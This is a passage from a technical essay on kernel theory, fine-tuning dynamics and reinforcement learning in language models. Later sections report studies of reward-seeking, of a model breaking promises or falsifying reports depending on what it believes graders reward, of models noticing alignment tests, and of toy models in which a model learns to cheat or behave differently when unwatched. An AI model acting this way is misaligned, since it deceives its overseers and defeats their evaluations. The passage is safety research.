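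This progress suggests that a kernel could help predict whether the agent learns to pursue the coin or to move right, though not whether a network will be deceptive. An eigenfunction assigns a number to each input, so it can describe a patch, a background or a direction. Whether a network is deceptive depends on why it produces its outputs. One can calculate a prior probability for a particular pattern of good and bad behavior only after listing the inputs and outputs. The post also raised the question of whether one could prove that a network is unlikely to learn an algorithm that searches through possible plans, but a prior over functions can't distinguish a search from a lookup table with the same outputs.

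### Does a theory of generalization have to describe features?

The commenter who argued that the right prior would be enough to predict how a network generalizes accepted that the NTK ignores the path training takes and would therefore have trouble with transfer. The commenter's other example was Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that weighs every possible program by its length. It learns no features, yet in theory hardly any method predicts better. A real network that learns features could be an efficient approximation to a rule like this, which doesn't. Real networks do generalize better than the NTK, but the commenter thought the reason might be a slightly better implicit prior rather than feature learning.

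The other commenter's example of useful units inside trained networks was a family of units that work together to detect curves. Such features help with related tasks, so it would be a strange coincidence if they didn't help with the task the network was trained on.

The diagonal network supports both sides. Woodworth and colleagues proved that, among all the input weights that fit the data, training selects those that minimize a fixed penalty. When the initial weights are large, the penalty is the sum of the squared input weights, which leads to the kernel's compromise. When they are tiny, it is close to the sum of the absolute values. In the toy case, fitting the label takes an input weight of 0.58 on the rightward signal alone or 1 on the coin alone, so the penalty is lower for going right. One can write down this penalty before training without referring to hidden units, so the first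 commenter was right that a fixed rule can predict a network that leaves the kernel regime.

However, no kernel corresponds to the sum of absolute values. Woodworth and colleagues found this penalty, and therefore the right prior, by working out how the weights inside the network grow. For matrix factorization, which is only slightly more complicated, they could derive the penalty only in special cases. The staircase labels also show that the gap between networks and kernels is not always small.

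Brown and Young measured the prior instead of deriving it. This method requires hundreds of trained agents and works only for the kinds of objects they encountered. A Bayesian account also implies that the order of the data doesn't matter. In these mazes, reversing the two stages sometimes changed an agent's preferences considerably, but a version of the model that ignored order predicted almost as well overall.

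A prior over behavior is useful for answering questions about known goals in situations that developers can describe. For example, they might ask whether the agent will go right when the coin is behind it, whether moving the coin in 1% of the levels would be enough to change that, or which of two training setups makes the wrong goal less likely. Answering these questions doesn't require finding a goal inside the network, and developers can test the predictions.

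Answering questions about oversight often requires knowing the network's features. Developers may want to know whether the network has a variable for the coin that they could monitor or edit, as Mini and colleagues edited the one for the cheese, or whether it behaves well only because it recognizes a test. A defender of priors can reply that two networks with the same outputs on every possible input are equally safe, whatever is inside them, but this holds only if training has stopped. Outside the kernel limit, networks with identical outputs can respond differently to further training, as in Yang and Hu's example of two ReLU networks. Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning to cover hidden representations as well as performance, partly to help researchers who reverse-engineer trained networks for safety.

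No one can check every possible input, either. Langosco and colleagues had to think of building a wall that their agent could walk through to discover that the agent was not heading for the wall. A perfect prior would have predicted the same result, but only if someone had thought to apply it to such a wall.

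## How kernels taken after pretraining predict the effects of fine-tuning

The strongest evidence that kernel theory applies to the dispositions of language models comes from kernels computed after pretraining, called local kernels here.

### A kernel that contains learned features

In the earlier example, the model's refusals did not spread from burglary to fraud because the requests shared few words. In a pretrained network, however, hidden units that respond to crimes are active on both requests, so a training step on one request changes many of the weights that matter for the other. The two requests can therefore be similar under the local kernel.

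The theorems showing that the kernel stays constant during training assume random weights and infinite width. A pretrained network has neither, so experiments are needed to determine whether its kernel remains accurate during fine-tuning. If it does, the fine-tuning is lazy even though the pretraining was rich.

### When the kernel matches fine-tuning

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model that fills in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks, with as few as 16 examples per class. A prompt turned each task into filling in a blank. After a film review, for example, the prompt added "It was" and a blank, and the model chose between "great" and "terrible". The researchers fine-tuned the model as usual. Separately, they computed the kernel from the pretrained model's gradients and used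 it to fit the same examples without changing the model.

| Task, with 16 examples per class | Fine-tuning | Local kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| Is a sentence subjective? (Subj) | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| What is a news story about? (AG News) | 84.2% | 82.1% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 65.7% | 57.8% |
| What type of question is this? (TREC) | 80.3% | 56.0% |

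On 12 of the 14 tasks, the kernel consistently reached at least 90% of the performance of fine-tuning. Two different methods can be equally accurate, so to test whether fine-tuning works like a kernel method, Malladi and colleagues also checked whether the linearized network recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and whether the kernel was similar before and after fine-tuning. Eight tasks passed both checks. The thresholds were lenient, since a network could pass even if nonlinear effects produced almost half of its improvement.

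"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" attributes the kernel's predictive success to how little a pretrained model with a good prompt has left to learn. The paper proves that fine-tuning becomes lazy if the model's initial error on the task shrinks to zero as the model gets wider. This fits the criterion of Chizat and colleagues, under which starting close to the target makes training lazy, as does multiplying the model's output by a large factor.

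The kernel's failures partly support this explanation. For TREC, the prompt was only a colon, which gave the model little indication of what to do, so fine-tuning had to change the model more. Even with 64 examples per class, the kernel reached only 77.8%, while fine-tuning reached 93.2%. The kernel also did worse when the researchers replaced the prompt with a new output layer, even though they fitted that layer on its own first. On tasks where the kernel had trailed fine-tuning by 3 percentage points with a prompt, it trailed by up to 16 without one.

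Other results don't fit. On two tasks that involve comparing sentences, the pretrained model did little better than chance, yet the kernel often came close to matching fine-tuning. On SNLI and a similar task, the pretrained model started well above chance, but the kernel did worse than fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues don't explain this. They also tested only one model, with small amounts of data.

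An explicit penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights can also make fine-tuning lazier. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2025) shows that this penalty makes fine-tuning equivalent to learning with the kernel.

### A kernel term and an error term

Classification accuracy says little about dispositions. For those, one wants to know how training a model on one response changes its responses to other prompts. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, provide a formula for this. After one gradient step on prompt x with response y, the log-probabilities of the possible next words after another prompt x′ change by about

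−η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

The error term G is the difference between the model's probabilities and the training target. The kernel term K determines how much the correction at x carries over to x′. The factor A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities, so one word can become more likely only if others become less likely.

If a model can only refuse or comply, training it to refuse request x follows the same rule as rewarding the CoinRun agent for going right, with a reward of 1. Here f is the score of refusing minus the score of complying, and p is the probability of refusing:

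Δf(x′) = η × K(x′, x) × (1 − p(x))

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and a model refuses requests for help with burglary and fraud half the time. If the local kernel between the two requests is 16, one step of training the model to refuse the burglary request raises f for the fraud request by 0.8, and the model then refuses fraud 69% of the time. With a kernel value of 2, which a random network might give, refusals of fraud rise only to 52%. The change in f is also proportional to the error term for the burglary request. If the model already refuses that request 99% of the time, the same step raises refusals of fraud from 50% to only 50.4%, even with a kernel value of 16.

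*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to over-refusal, in which a model's refusals spread to harmless requests. The analysis covers only the first word of each response, because the formula is more complicated for whole sequences.

The formula is accurate for any single small step, whether or not training is lazy. Predicting many steps requires a further assumption about how the kernel changes. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that Ren and Sutherland found support for a weaker condition than a constant kernel, which is that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. Under this condition, the kernel may grow or shrink as long as examples about burglary continue to affect those about fraud more than those about cooking. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*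 (2025), extends the formula to training on human preferences, where the error term has a different form.

### How a preference passes through lists of numbers

Kernel values can be high between texts that seem to have nothing in common. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a trait from a teacher model by training on data unrelated to the trait, provided both models start from the same weights. They called this subliminal learning.

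Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. They instructed the teacher to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only responses that consisted of whole numbers from 0 to 999, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of these responses. When they asked this student in ten different ways for its favorite animal, it chose the cat in 91.1% of responses. The original model chose the cat in 3.1% of responses, and a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction did so in 2.9%.

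A small digit classifier makes the cause easier to study. It has 100 hidden units, one output for each of the ten digits, and 20 "ghost" outputs with no task. The teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits with 96.4% accuracy, without any training on its ghost outputs. The student then learned to match the teacher's ghost outputs on images of random noise, with no digit images or labels in its training data.

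| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| No training | 8.4% |
| Same initial weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Different initial weights | 9.5% |
| Same initial weights, hidden layer frozen | 8.4% |
| Same initial weights, output layers frozen | 73.1% |

The student must therefore have learned through its hidden layer. A first-order argument explains why the shared start matters. Let the student have weights θ₀ and the teacher θ₀ + d, where d is the change from the teacher's training. Let g be the gradient of a ghost output on a noise image. To first order, the teacher's ghost output is higher than the student's by g·d. A gradient step to match it moves the student by η(g·d)g, and the inner product of this movement with d is

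η(g·d)²

A square is never negative, so to first order, imitating the teacher on any input can't move the student away from the teacher. If the teacher got to its weights by one small gradient step on some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, whatever trait the loss rewards. If the student and teacher start from different weights, the gap between their ghost outputs mostly reflects that accidental difference, so closing the gap doesn't move the student in the direction d.

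Li and colleagues restate this in terms of kernels, which shows how the effect reaches the student's answers. Let k be the kernel value between one digit output on a picture of a seven and one ghost output on a noise image. The teacher's step on the seven changes its ghost output in proportion to k. When the student imitates this change, its digit output also changes in proportion to k, so the total effect is proportional to k². If k is −0.3, the teacher's ghost output falls, the student lowers its own to match, and this raises the student's digit output by 0.09 units. If the two networks have different random weights, their kernel values are unrelated. They might be 0.3 and −0.2, which gives −0.06, and over many inputs these products average to about zero.

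This guarantee covers a single step by each network. Over longer training, the gradients drift and the teacher's other examples interfere, but Li and colleagues assume these disturbances average out. Their measurements fit that assumption. Over 1,500 steps, the student's progress toward the correct digits was noisy but persistently positive with shared weights, and close to zero with different ones.

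The theory fits the experiment with cats less well. The teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its instructions, so there was no weight change d. The derivation would apply only if the instruction had roughly the same effect as some small change in the weights. Li and colleagues did not test this, nor did they compute the language model's kernel. They predict that more varied prompts transfer a trait better, and students trained on answers to medical questions chose the cat only 34.3% of the time. But students trained on responses to random English words reached only 63.1%, and it isn't obvious that lists of numbers are more varied than those.

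### The effect in the strict kernel limit

In the kernel limit, separate outputs don't affect each other, so subliminal learning through ghost outputs should vanish there. With n hidden units, the kernel value k between two outputs is about 1/√n, so the effect of one ghost output is about k² = 1/n, and the effect of 20 is about 20/n:

| Hidden units | Kernel value k | Effect of 20 ghost outputs |
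|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |

An effect of 1 would be about as strong as training on the labeled digit. More training on the same noise images doesn't strengthen the effect, because the teacher's ghost outputs have moved by only about 1/√n and the student soon matches them. In a very wide network, the remaining effect is too small to override the student's random initial answers.

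With 100 units, as in the experiment of Li and colleagues, the effect is far from negligible. It should also grow with the number of ghost outputs, and accuracy did rise sharply between one and ten ghost outputs before leveling off. In the kernel limit, the width grows while the number of outputs stays fixed, and language models are even further from this limit. Qwen2.5-7B represents each position in a text with 3,584 numbers in its last hidden layer, but it has an output for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands. Matching all of these outputs comes close to matching the hidden layer.

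A kernel computed from the actual finite network, with its accidental couplings, is enough to explain subliminal learning, although it doesn't occur in the kernel limit. The effect doesn't require features from pretraining, since the digit classifier starts from random weights.

### An equation for losing and regaining alignment

Safety training often wears off with further fine-tuning, even on harmless data. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive an equation for this from Ren and Sutherland's formula, assuming that the relative influences in the kernel stay stable. They define the alignment score S as the probability that the model gives an aligned response, such as a safe one.

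In the simplest case, the model answers with a single token and the kernel treats all tokens as unrelated. One step of fine-tuning then changes the score by

ΔS = η × S(1 − S) × [(q₊ − q₋)·p − S Σq₊² + (1 − S) Σq₋²]

Here q₊ lists how the model divides its probability among the aligned responses, q₋ does the same for the others, and p is the distribution of responses in the training data. The sums are over the squared entries of each list.

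The term with p is the driving force. It is positive if the training data resemble the model's aligned responses more than its misaligned ones. The other two terms are the rebound force, which doesn't depend on the data. It arises because each step lowers the score of every response in proportion to its current probability and raises the scores of the responses in the data. The score of a response that holds most of the probability is therefore lowered the most.

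Suppose a model is safe 90% of the time and we fine-tune it on data that resemble neither its safe nor its unsafe responses, so that the driving force is zero. Its unsafe responses are spread evenly over ten possibilities, so Σq₋² = 0.1. If it always refuses with the same sentence, Σq₊² = 1 and the score changes by

η × 0.09 × (−0.9 + 0.01) = −0.080η

If the model instead uses ten different refusals equally often, Σq₊² = 0.1 and the change is only −0.007η. The model with one stock refusal loses its safety about eleven times as fast. With a realistic kernel, protection also depends on how similar the refusals are under that kernel, so ten nearly identical ones offer little more protection than one.

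By the same reasoning in reverse, a model that is misaligned in a narrow way should recover quickly. But the simplified equation does not explain why a model would return to its pretrained behavior in particular. The rebound force is zero where S Σq₊² = (1 − S) Σq₋². If both kinds of response are equally concentrated, this happens at S = 50%, regardless of how the pretrained model behaved.

### Tests with safe and misaligned models

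Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on models with two to eight billion parameters. They trained each model toward a behavior, then in the opposite direction, and then repeated the original training. One behavior was giving safe answers to dangerous requests. Another was emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data leads to broadly bad behavior. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they found that models trained to write insecure code, but not those trained on secure code, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on unrelated questions.

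To study emergent misalignment, Huang and colleagues trained models on bad advice and then on good advice, and measured the share of misaligned answers to 44 questions. A few steps of training on good advice reversed most of the misalignment. Safety training was just as easy to undo. Both reversals were fast no matter how long the original training had lasted.

To vary how concentrated the responses were, the researchers taught models to refuse in four ways, from a single fixed sentence to answers rewritten in ten styles. Models with less varied refusals lost their safety faster, even when the second stage used only ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. That case is the most direct test of the rebound force, because such data should exert little driving force.

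The equation also predicts that earlier training can still affect the model after it has been reversed. Reversing the training can return S to its original value without restoring how the model divides its probability among the aligned responses. If the refusal used in training made up 10% of the model's safe responses at first and makes up 50% after the reversal, its contribution to the driving force is five times as large when training resumes, so the model should relearn faster.

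It did, and more so the longer the original training had lasted. To make the comparison fair, Huang and colleagues started the third stage from models whose scores had returned to their original level. They also measured the average log-probability per token that these models, versions of Gemma-2-2B, gave to the original training data. Averaged over three runs, the results were:

| Steps of original training | Safe answers | Bad advice |
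|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.38 | −2.33 |
| 128 | −1.15 | −2.16 |
| 256 | −1.11 | −2.19 |
| 512 | −1.07 | −2.10 |
| 1,024 | −1.04 | −2.14 |

The values for safe answers differ by 0.34 between the first and last rows, which makes each token about 1.4 times as likely. Some of the initial jump may come from the reversal stage, which the model in the first row never went through. The values for safe answers keep rising after that jump, which is better evidence of a trace, but the trend for bad advice is noisy. Either way, a model that has stopped misbehaving can still resume more quickly than a model that never misbehaved would start, and tests of its behavior alone would not reveal this.

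These experiments support the equation only indirectly. Huang and colleagues didn't measure either force, because the kernel and the response distributions are too large to compute for such models. Many theories would predict that a model learns something faster the second time. The rebound force also appears when the equation's kernel treats all responses as unrelated, so the success of its predictions is evidence more about how probabilities shift in training than about the local kernel.

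### Whether gradients reveal emergent misalignment in advance

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Follow the Gradient* that a local kernel often does not show, before fine-tuning, that insecure code will lead to harmful advice, as it should if it predicts how fine-tuning generalizes. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 matched secure ones with the gradients of harmful answers that the misaligned models gave later. Their measure is the probability that a random insecure example resembles the harmful answers more than a random secure one does, so 50% is chance.

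| Model | Before fine-tuning on insecure code | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 43.1% | 86.5% |

In Mistral, the gradients pointed slightly the wrong way before fine-tuning, but the link was strong afterward. If the kernel had stayed stable and determined the outcome, we would expect a clear link from the start. The result doesn't completely rule out that possibility, because the gradients were compressed and came from only the last four blocks of each model. The measure also combines the kernel with the error terms, which fine-tuning changes too.

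For less exotic safety problems, gradients taken in advance were useful. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, by how closely their gradients resembled those of unsafe responses. They then removed the top 20% and fine-tuned three small models on the rest. An automated attack that adds a string of characters to harmful requests succeeded less often against these models:

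| Model | All data | Filtered by a language model | Filtered by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The gradients came from a smaller model, Qwen 3 0.6B, that had not gone through this fine-tuning. So gradient similarity can identify harmful training data that look harmless to a reader, even across model families. But for Llama, the benefit disappeared when the researchers removed 40% of the data.

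In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied activations instead of gradients. Some questions bring out misalignment far more than others, and the activations a question produced before narrow fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in how well aligned the answers were afterward. The questions' activations also tended to shift in the same direction as those of the training prompts. Features from before fine-tuning therefore influence where misalignment appears. Zhang and colleagues point out that these features can't fully determine it, because then the same model would become misaligned on the same questions whatever narrow data it was trained on.

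### The features themselves

A local kernel is computed from the features the network already has. It can predict that refusals will spread from burglary to fraud only because pretraining has already produced features that respond to both. Kernel theory does not explain how those features formed. For this reason, Huang and colleagues restrict their stability assumption to fine-tuning and state that the kernel description does not capture pretraining. Recomputing the kernel at later stages, as Lin did for modular addition, shows which features have appeared but does not predict which will appear.

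Lazy fine-tuning could still produce new goals. Suppose a pretrained model has a variable for what its user wants but uses it only to predict text. Lazy fine-tuning could connect this variable to the model's actions, so that its value determines what the model steers toward. The model would then have a represented goal without learning a new feature, and a local kernel could in principle predict how this goal generalizes. The argument about the kernel limit doesn't cover this case.

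If the variable is missing after pretraining, fine-tuning would have to create it, which would change the local kernel. The Mistral results might be an example, but nobody has yet shown whether fine-tuning on insecure code created a new feature in Mistral or strengthened one that was not visible in the gradients before fine-tuning.

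## Whether reinforcement learning gives language models goals without new features

Alignment researchers blame reinforcement learning for unwanted goals more often than any other stage of training, because it rewards a language model for results without specifying how to get them. Measurements on small open models suggest that reinforcement learning is mostly lazy, at least for the first several hundred steps. If the same holds for the largest models, any goal that appears during this stage would have to use features that already existed after pretraining.

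### How well the linearized network fits

The measurements concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a math problem. The usual algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same problem, then makes those that score above their average more likely and the others less likely.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, linearized six publicly released models, each around the model it had started from. They put the actual weight change into the linear formula and measured how much the resulting word probabilities differed from the real model's. They used the KL divergence, which is zero if the two agree exactly.

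| Trained model | Training | Divergence from linearized network | Weights left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | reinforcement learning, math | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | reinforcement learning, code | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| Polaris-4B | reinforcement learning, math | 0.052 | 79.3% |
| GT-Qwen3-8B | reinforcement learning, math | 0.042 | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | supervised | 12.7 | 2.8% |
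| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | supervised | 17.9 | 69.5% |

A divergence of 0.05 is about the difference between a model that splits its probability evenly between two words and one that splits it 35 to 65. At 12.7, the linearized network typically gives the real model's words less than 1/300,000 of the probability that the real model gives them, so it is useless as an approximation. The number of unchanged weights does not explain the gap between the two divergences, since training left more of the weights unchanged in the supervised 8B model than in DeepScaleR.

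These figures would be more informative alongside the distance between each trained model and its starting point, which Nguyen and colleagues don't report. If reinforcement learning had moved a model by only 0.1, a linearized network that was off by 0.05 would miss much of the change. Malladi and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how much of the improvement the linearized network recovered. Nguyen and colleagues' test also takes the final weights from real training, so it doesn't check whether the kernel could have predicted them.

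The main directions of the models' hidden activations rotated only slightly during reinforcement learning and much more during supervised fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues also computed the empirical kernel of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 256 examples before and after each kind of training. The kernel barely changed under reinforcement learning and changed a lot under supervised fine-tuning. They ran each configuration only once, so we don't know how much these results vary from run to run.

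Reinforcement learning may look lazy mainly because it moves the weights so little. The model trains on its own answers, which are likely under its current probabilities, so each update makes only a small correction. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that supervised fine-tuning and distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, changed the weights 10 to 100 times more than reinforcement learning did. A linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances, so a supervised run that moved the weights as little as reinforcement learning does might be just as lazy. The small supervised runs of Malladi and colleagues were often lazy.

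### Straight paths and single directions

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) saved models at intervals during reinforcement learning and fitted a straight line to each weight's value over time. Across models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and three algorithms, the line explained between 73% and 87% of the variation in the median weight. The log-probabilities of words in a fixed set of solutions were about as linear. For example, "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, and "alternatively" less likely. In a supervised run, the line explained 43% of the variation in the median weight, but that run used a learning rate about a thousand times higher, so the comparison is weak.

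Wang and colleagues predicted the model's weights later in training by extending a straight line through its weights at the start and at step 300. The predicted models kept getting better at competition math until about step 900 and then got worse. They also alternated 20 steps of real training with 100 steps of projection. After 180 real steps, the model reached an accuracy that took ordinary training 1,100 steps.

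Moving in a straight line over time, however, differs from lazy training. In the kernel limit, the example with two training points approached its labels along a curve, 1 − e^(−0.8ηt). Conversely, weights can move along a straight line for so long that the linearized network is no longer accurate. Wang and colleagues also found that hidden activations drifted steadily during training.

A theorem connects the straight lines to lazy training. If training is lazy, GRPO's updates keep pointing roughly along one fixed vector, the average gradient of the answers that the starting model already got right. The length of the update is proportional to √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate, and this factor only grows from 0.5 to 2 as p goes from 20% to 80%. This would explain the straight lines, but the proof assumes lazy training, so it can't be evidence that training is lazy.

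Cai and colleagues examined the total change that reinforcement learning made to each weight matrix. Any such change is a sum of simple parts, each of which detects one pattern in the matrix's input and adds one pattern to its output. They kept only the largest part for each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the full change and added it to the starting model. Across 13 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered an average of 99.17% of the trained model's performance. That figure is a ratio of accuracies, so it somewhat overstates how much of the improvement was recovered. If training had raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, a model with 99.17% of the final accuracy would have 93% of the gain. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation needed many more parts.

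Such a simple change can still create a feature. In the setting of Damian and colleagues, if the label depends on a single direction, the first gradient step moves the incoming weights of every hidden unit along that direction. This change is essentially one part of the kind Cai and colleagues kept, and it is how the network learns its feature. The result of Cai and colleagues therefore suggests that reinforcement learning makes a simple change to the network, but it doesn't show that the features stay the same.

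The local kernel also helps explain why reinforcement learning often makes models more confident and their answers less varied. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, splits the kernel into two parts, one of which is the inner product of the model's final hidden activations on two texts. These activations point in similar directions even for unrelated texts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. Through this part of the kernel, rewarding a word in one context also makes it more likely in nearly every other context.

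To learn when a word is appropriate, the model must rely on the other part of the kernel, which depends on the output layer's weights. Tomihari found that the output layer approached its final state sooner than the other layers, and argues that effective learning requires changing this part of the kernel early. This fits poorly with a strictly constant kernel but is compatible with hidden features that hardly change.

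### What longer training adds

Lazy training should help most with problems that suit the model's existing features, and this is what Nguyen and colleagues saw. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 512 steps on math problems of varying difficulty. Accuracy rose on the easy problems but barely rose on the hard ones, even when the model trained only on those.

They also measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. On a set of olympiad problems, coverage was 68.8% before training, 66.4% after training on easy problems and 69.9% after training on hard ones. When they extended the training on hard problems to 2,048 steps, the linearized network began to lose accuracy. The model solved more and more of the problems it had never solved before training, but it lost the ability to solve easy ones.

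An experiment with a digit classifier suggests that the laziness comes from pretraining, not from reinforcement learning itself. Reinforcement learning reduced coverage when the classifier had been pretrained on data in which the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest, but not when it started from random weights. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the classifier took to learn the rare digits. The maze and CoinRun networks also learned through reinforcement learning alone, which is how the maze network acquired its cheese channels.

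In the 2025 ProRL project, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model for an unusually long time on varied reasoning tasks. On some tasks, the original model failed no matter how many times they sampled from it, while the trained model succeeded every time. This is the best-known evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only brings out what a model can already do.

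A new ability does not require a new feature, though. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the original model gets each one right 30% of the time. It completes the task about once in 170,000 attempts, so it would seem incapable in any practical test. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the task 60% of the time. The original model could already do every step, and training only made it more reliable. ProRL shows that reinforcement learning can greatly extend what a model does, but finding out whether the model's features changed would require looking inside it.

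All of these results come from models with at most 32 billion parameters. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warns that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming too expensive for open research, so outsiders may not be able to repeat the measurements on frontier models. It isn't obvious whether training those models is more or less lazy. Frontier developers train for longer and on harder tasks, which should push a model out of the lazy regime. But a stronger model starts closer to solving each task, which by Malladi and colleagues' reasoning should make training lazier.

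### Siding with the grader

There is evidence from a frontier model for one possible goal, reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model tries to do whatever it predicts its grader will reward, even if its users or developers want something else. Ordinary tests can't easily detect this because a model whose goal is to help and a model whose goal is a high score behave alike whenever the grader rewards helping. CoinRun had the same problem, since an agent that sought the coin and an agent that sought the end of the level behaved alike when the coin was at the end.

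Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated what graders reward from what the developer wants by changing a model's beliefs about them. They wrote synthetic articles, papers and textbook passages in which graders reward writing Python loops as list comprehensions, while the developer prefers for-loops. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies ordinary coding tasks that mentioned neither preference.

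The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use comprehensions. If the first copy uses them 80% of the time and the second 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that follows the developer instead has a negative gap. Both copies read about both styles, and only the preferences are swapped. This controls for the possibility that a model uses more comprehensions simply because it has just read a lot about them.

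Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to several versions of OpenAI's o3 from one run of reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. Averaged over three aspects of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow from earlier to later versions. They also tested conflicts between other authorities, such as the developer and a fictional EU regulation. Those gaps stayed small and comparatively flat, which makes it unlikely that the grader gap grew only because later versions were better at learning facts from documents.

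The effect also appeared in tests of honesty. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds it can't finish the task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders reward honesty or task completion, but this belief made little difference for the early version. A second test, in which the model can falsify regulatory reports to avoid negative consequences, gave the same result.

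The researchers checked the method on models whose dispositions they knew. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its grading, and its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned to do this only weakly. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks each model's gaps favored the authority it had learned to please. The unmodified model's 33-point gap suggests that gaps above zero are common, so the trend in o3 is more informative than any single value.

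This experiment comes close to showing a represented goal. Mini and colleagues changed an activation that encoded a location, and the maze network moved toward that location. Højmark and colleagues changed the model's belief about what the grader prefers, and its behavior changed to match. Their intervention is less precise, because fine-tuning on documents changes many weights at once and doesn't locate the variable. But a fixed habit of writing comprehensions could not produce such a gap, so the late model's choices must depend on something that represents the grader's preference.

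Other work on the same run found that the model reasoned more about oversight as training went on. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), researchers at OpenAI report that o3 said it was in an alignment test in 2% of such tests at the start of the run and 20.6% at the end, although the run contained no alignment training. Longer reasoning did not explain the increase in talk of graders and oversight, because this talk also increased where the reasoning stayed about the same length. In one of the environments the researchers examined closely, it increased with no net change in the rate of misaligned actions, so thinking about the grader did not by itself make the model behave worse.

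### Toy models of which strategies win

Several groups have tried to explain such trends with models simple enough to solve. Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the outcome, treats the language model as a choice among a few strategies. In each step of training, the score of strategy i changes by

η × pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

where pᵢ is the strategy's current probability, rᵢ its reward and r̄ the average reward. The factor pᵢ is there because the model learns only from strategies that it tries.

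Suppose a model fails a task 85% of the time. It succeeds 10% of the time by trying to help and 5% of the time by trying to please the grader, and both kinds of success earn the same reward. The score for helping then rises twice as fast as the score for pleasing the grader. This makes helping more common, so its score rises faster still. By the time failures have dropped to 1%, the model tries to help about 95% of the time and tries to please the grader about 4% of the time, so the ratio between the two has grown from 2:1 to more than 20:1.

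If we swap the starting values, the model learns to please the grader instead. The success rate follows exactly the same curve in both cases, so nobody watching training could tell the two models apart, but they may act very differently once nobody is grading them. The strategy a model learns first can also be temporary. If the honest strategy works on only 80% of tasks and cheating works on all of them, a model that starts out rarely cheating will learn the honest strategy first, then switch to cheating if training continues long enough.

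Chance also matters, because real training samples only a few answers at a time. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, ran GRPO 60 times from the same 2-billion-parameter model, with the same prompts in the same order. The runs produced quite different characters, including one devoted to loving the universe and one loyal to the Party. The experiment illustrates how small early differences can grow, but it exaggerates the effect because each model assigned its own rewards and so could change what training selected for.

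*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, extends this kind of model to many training environments. In each environment, the language model can reason about reward or rely on a local habit. Practice in one environment strengthens the same approach in others. Suppose reasoning about reward carries over to every other environment at 10% strength, while a local habit carries over at 1%. With one environment, neither has an advantage. With 100 environments, reasoning about reward receives a push of 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 in each one, and the habit receives 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99.

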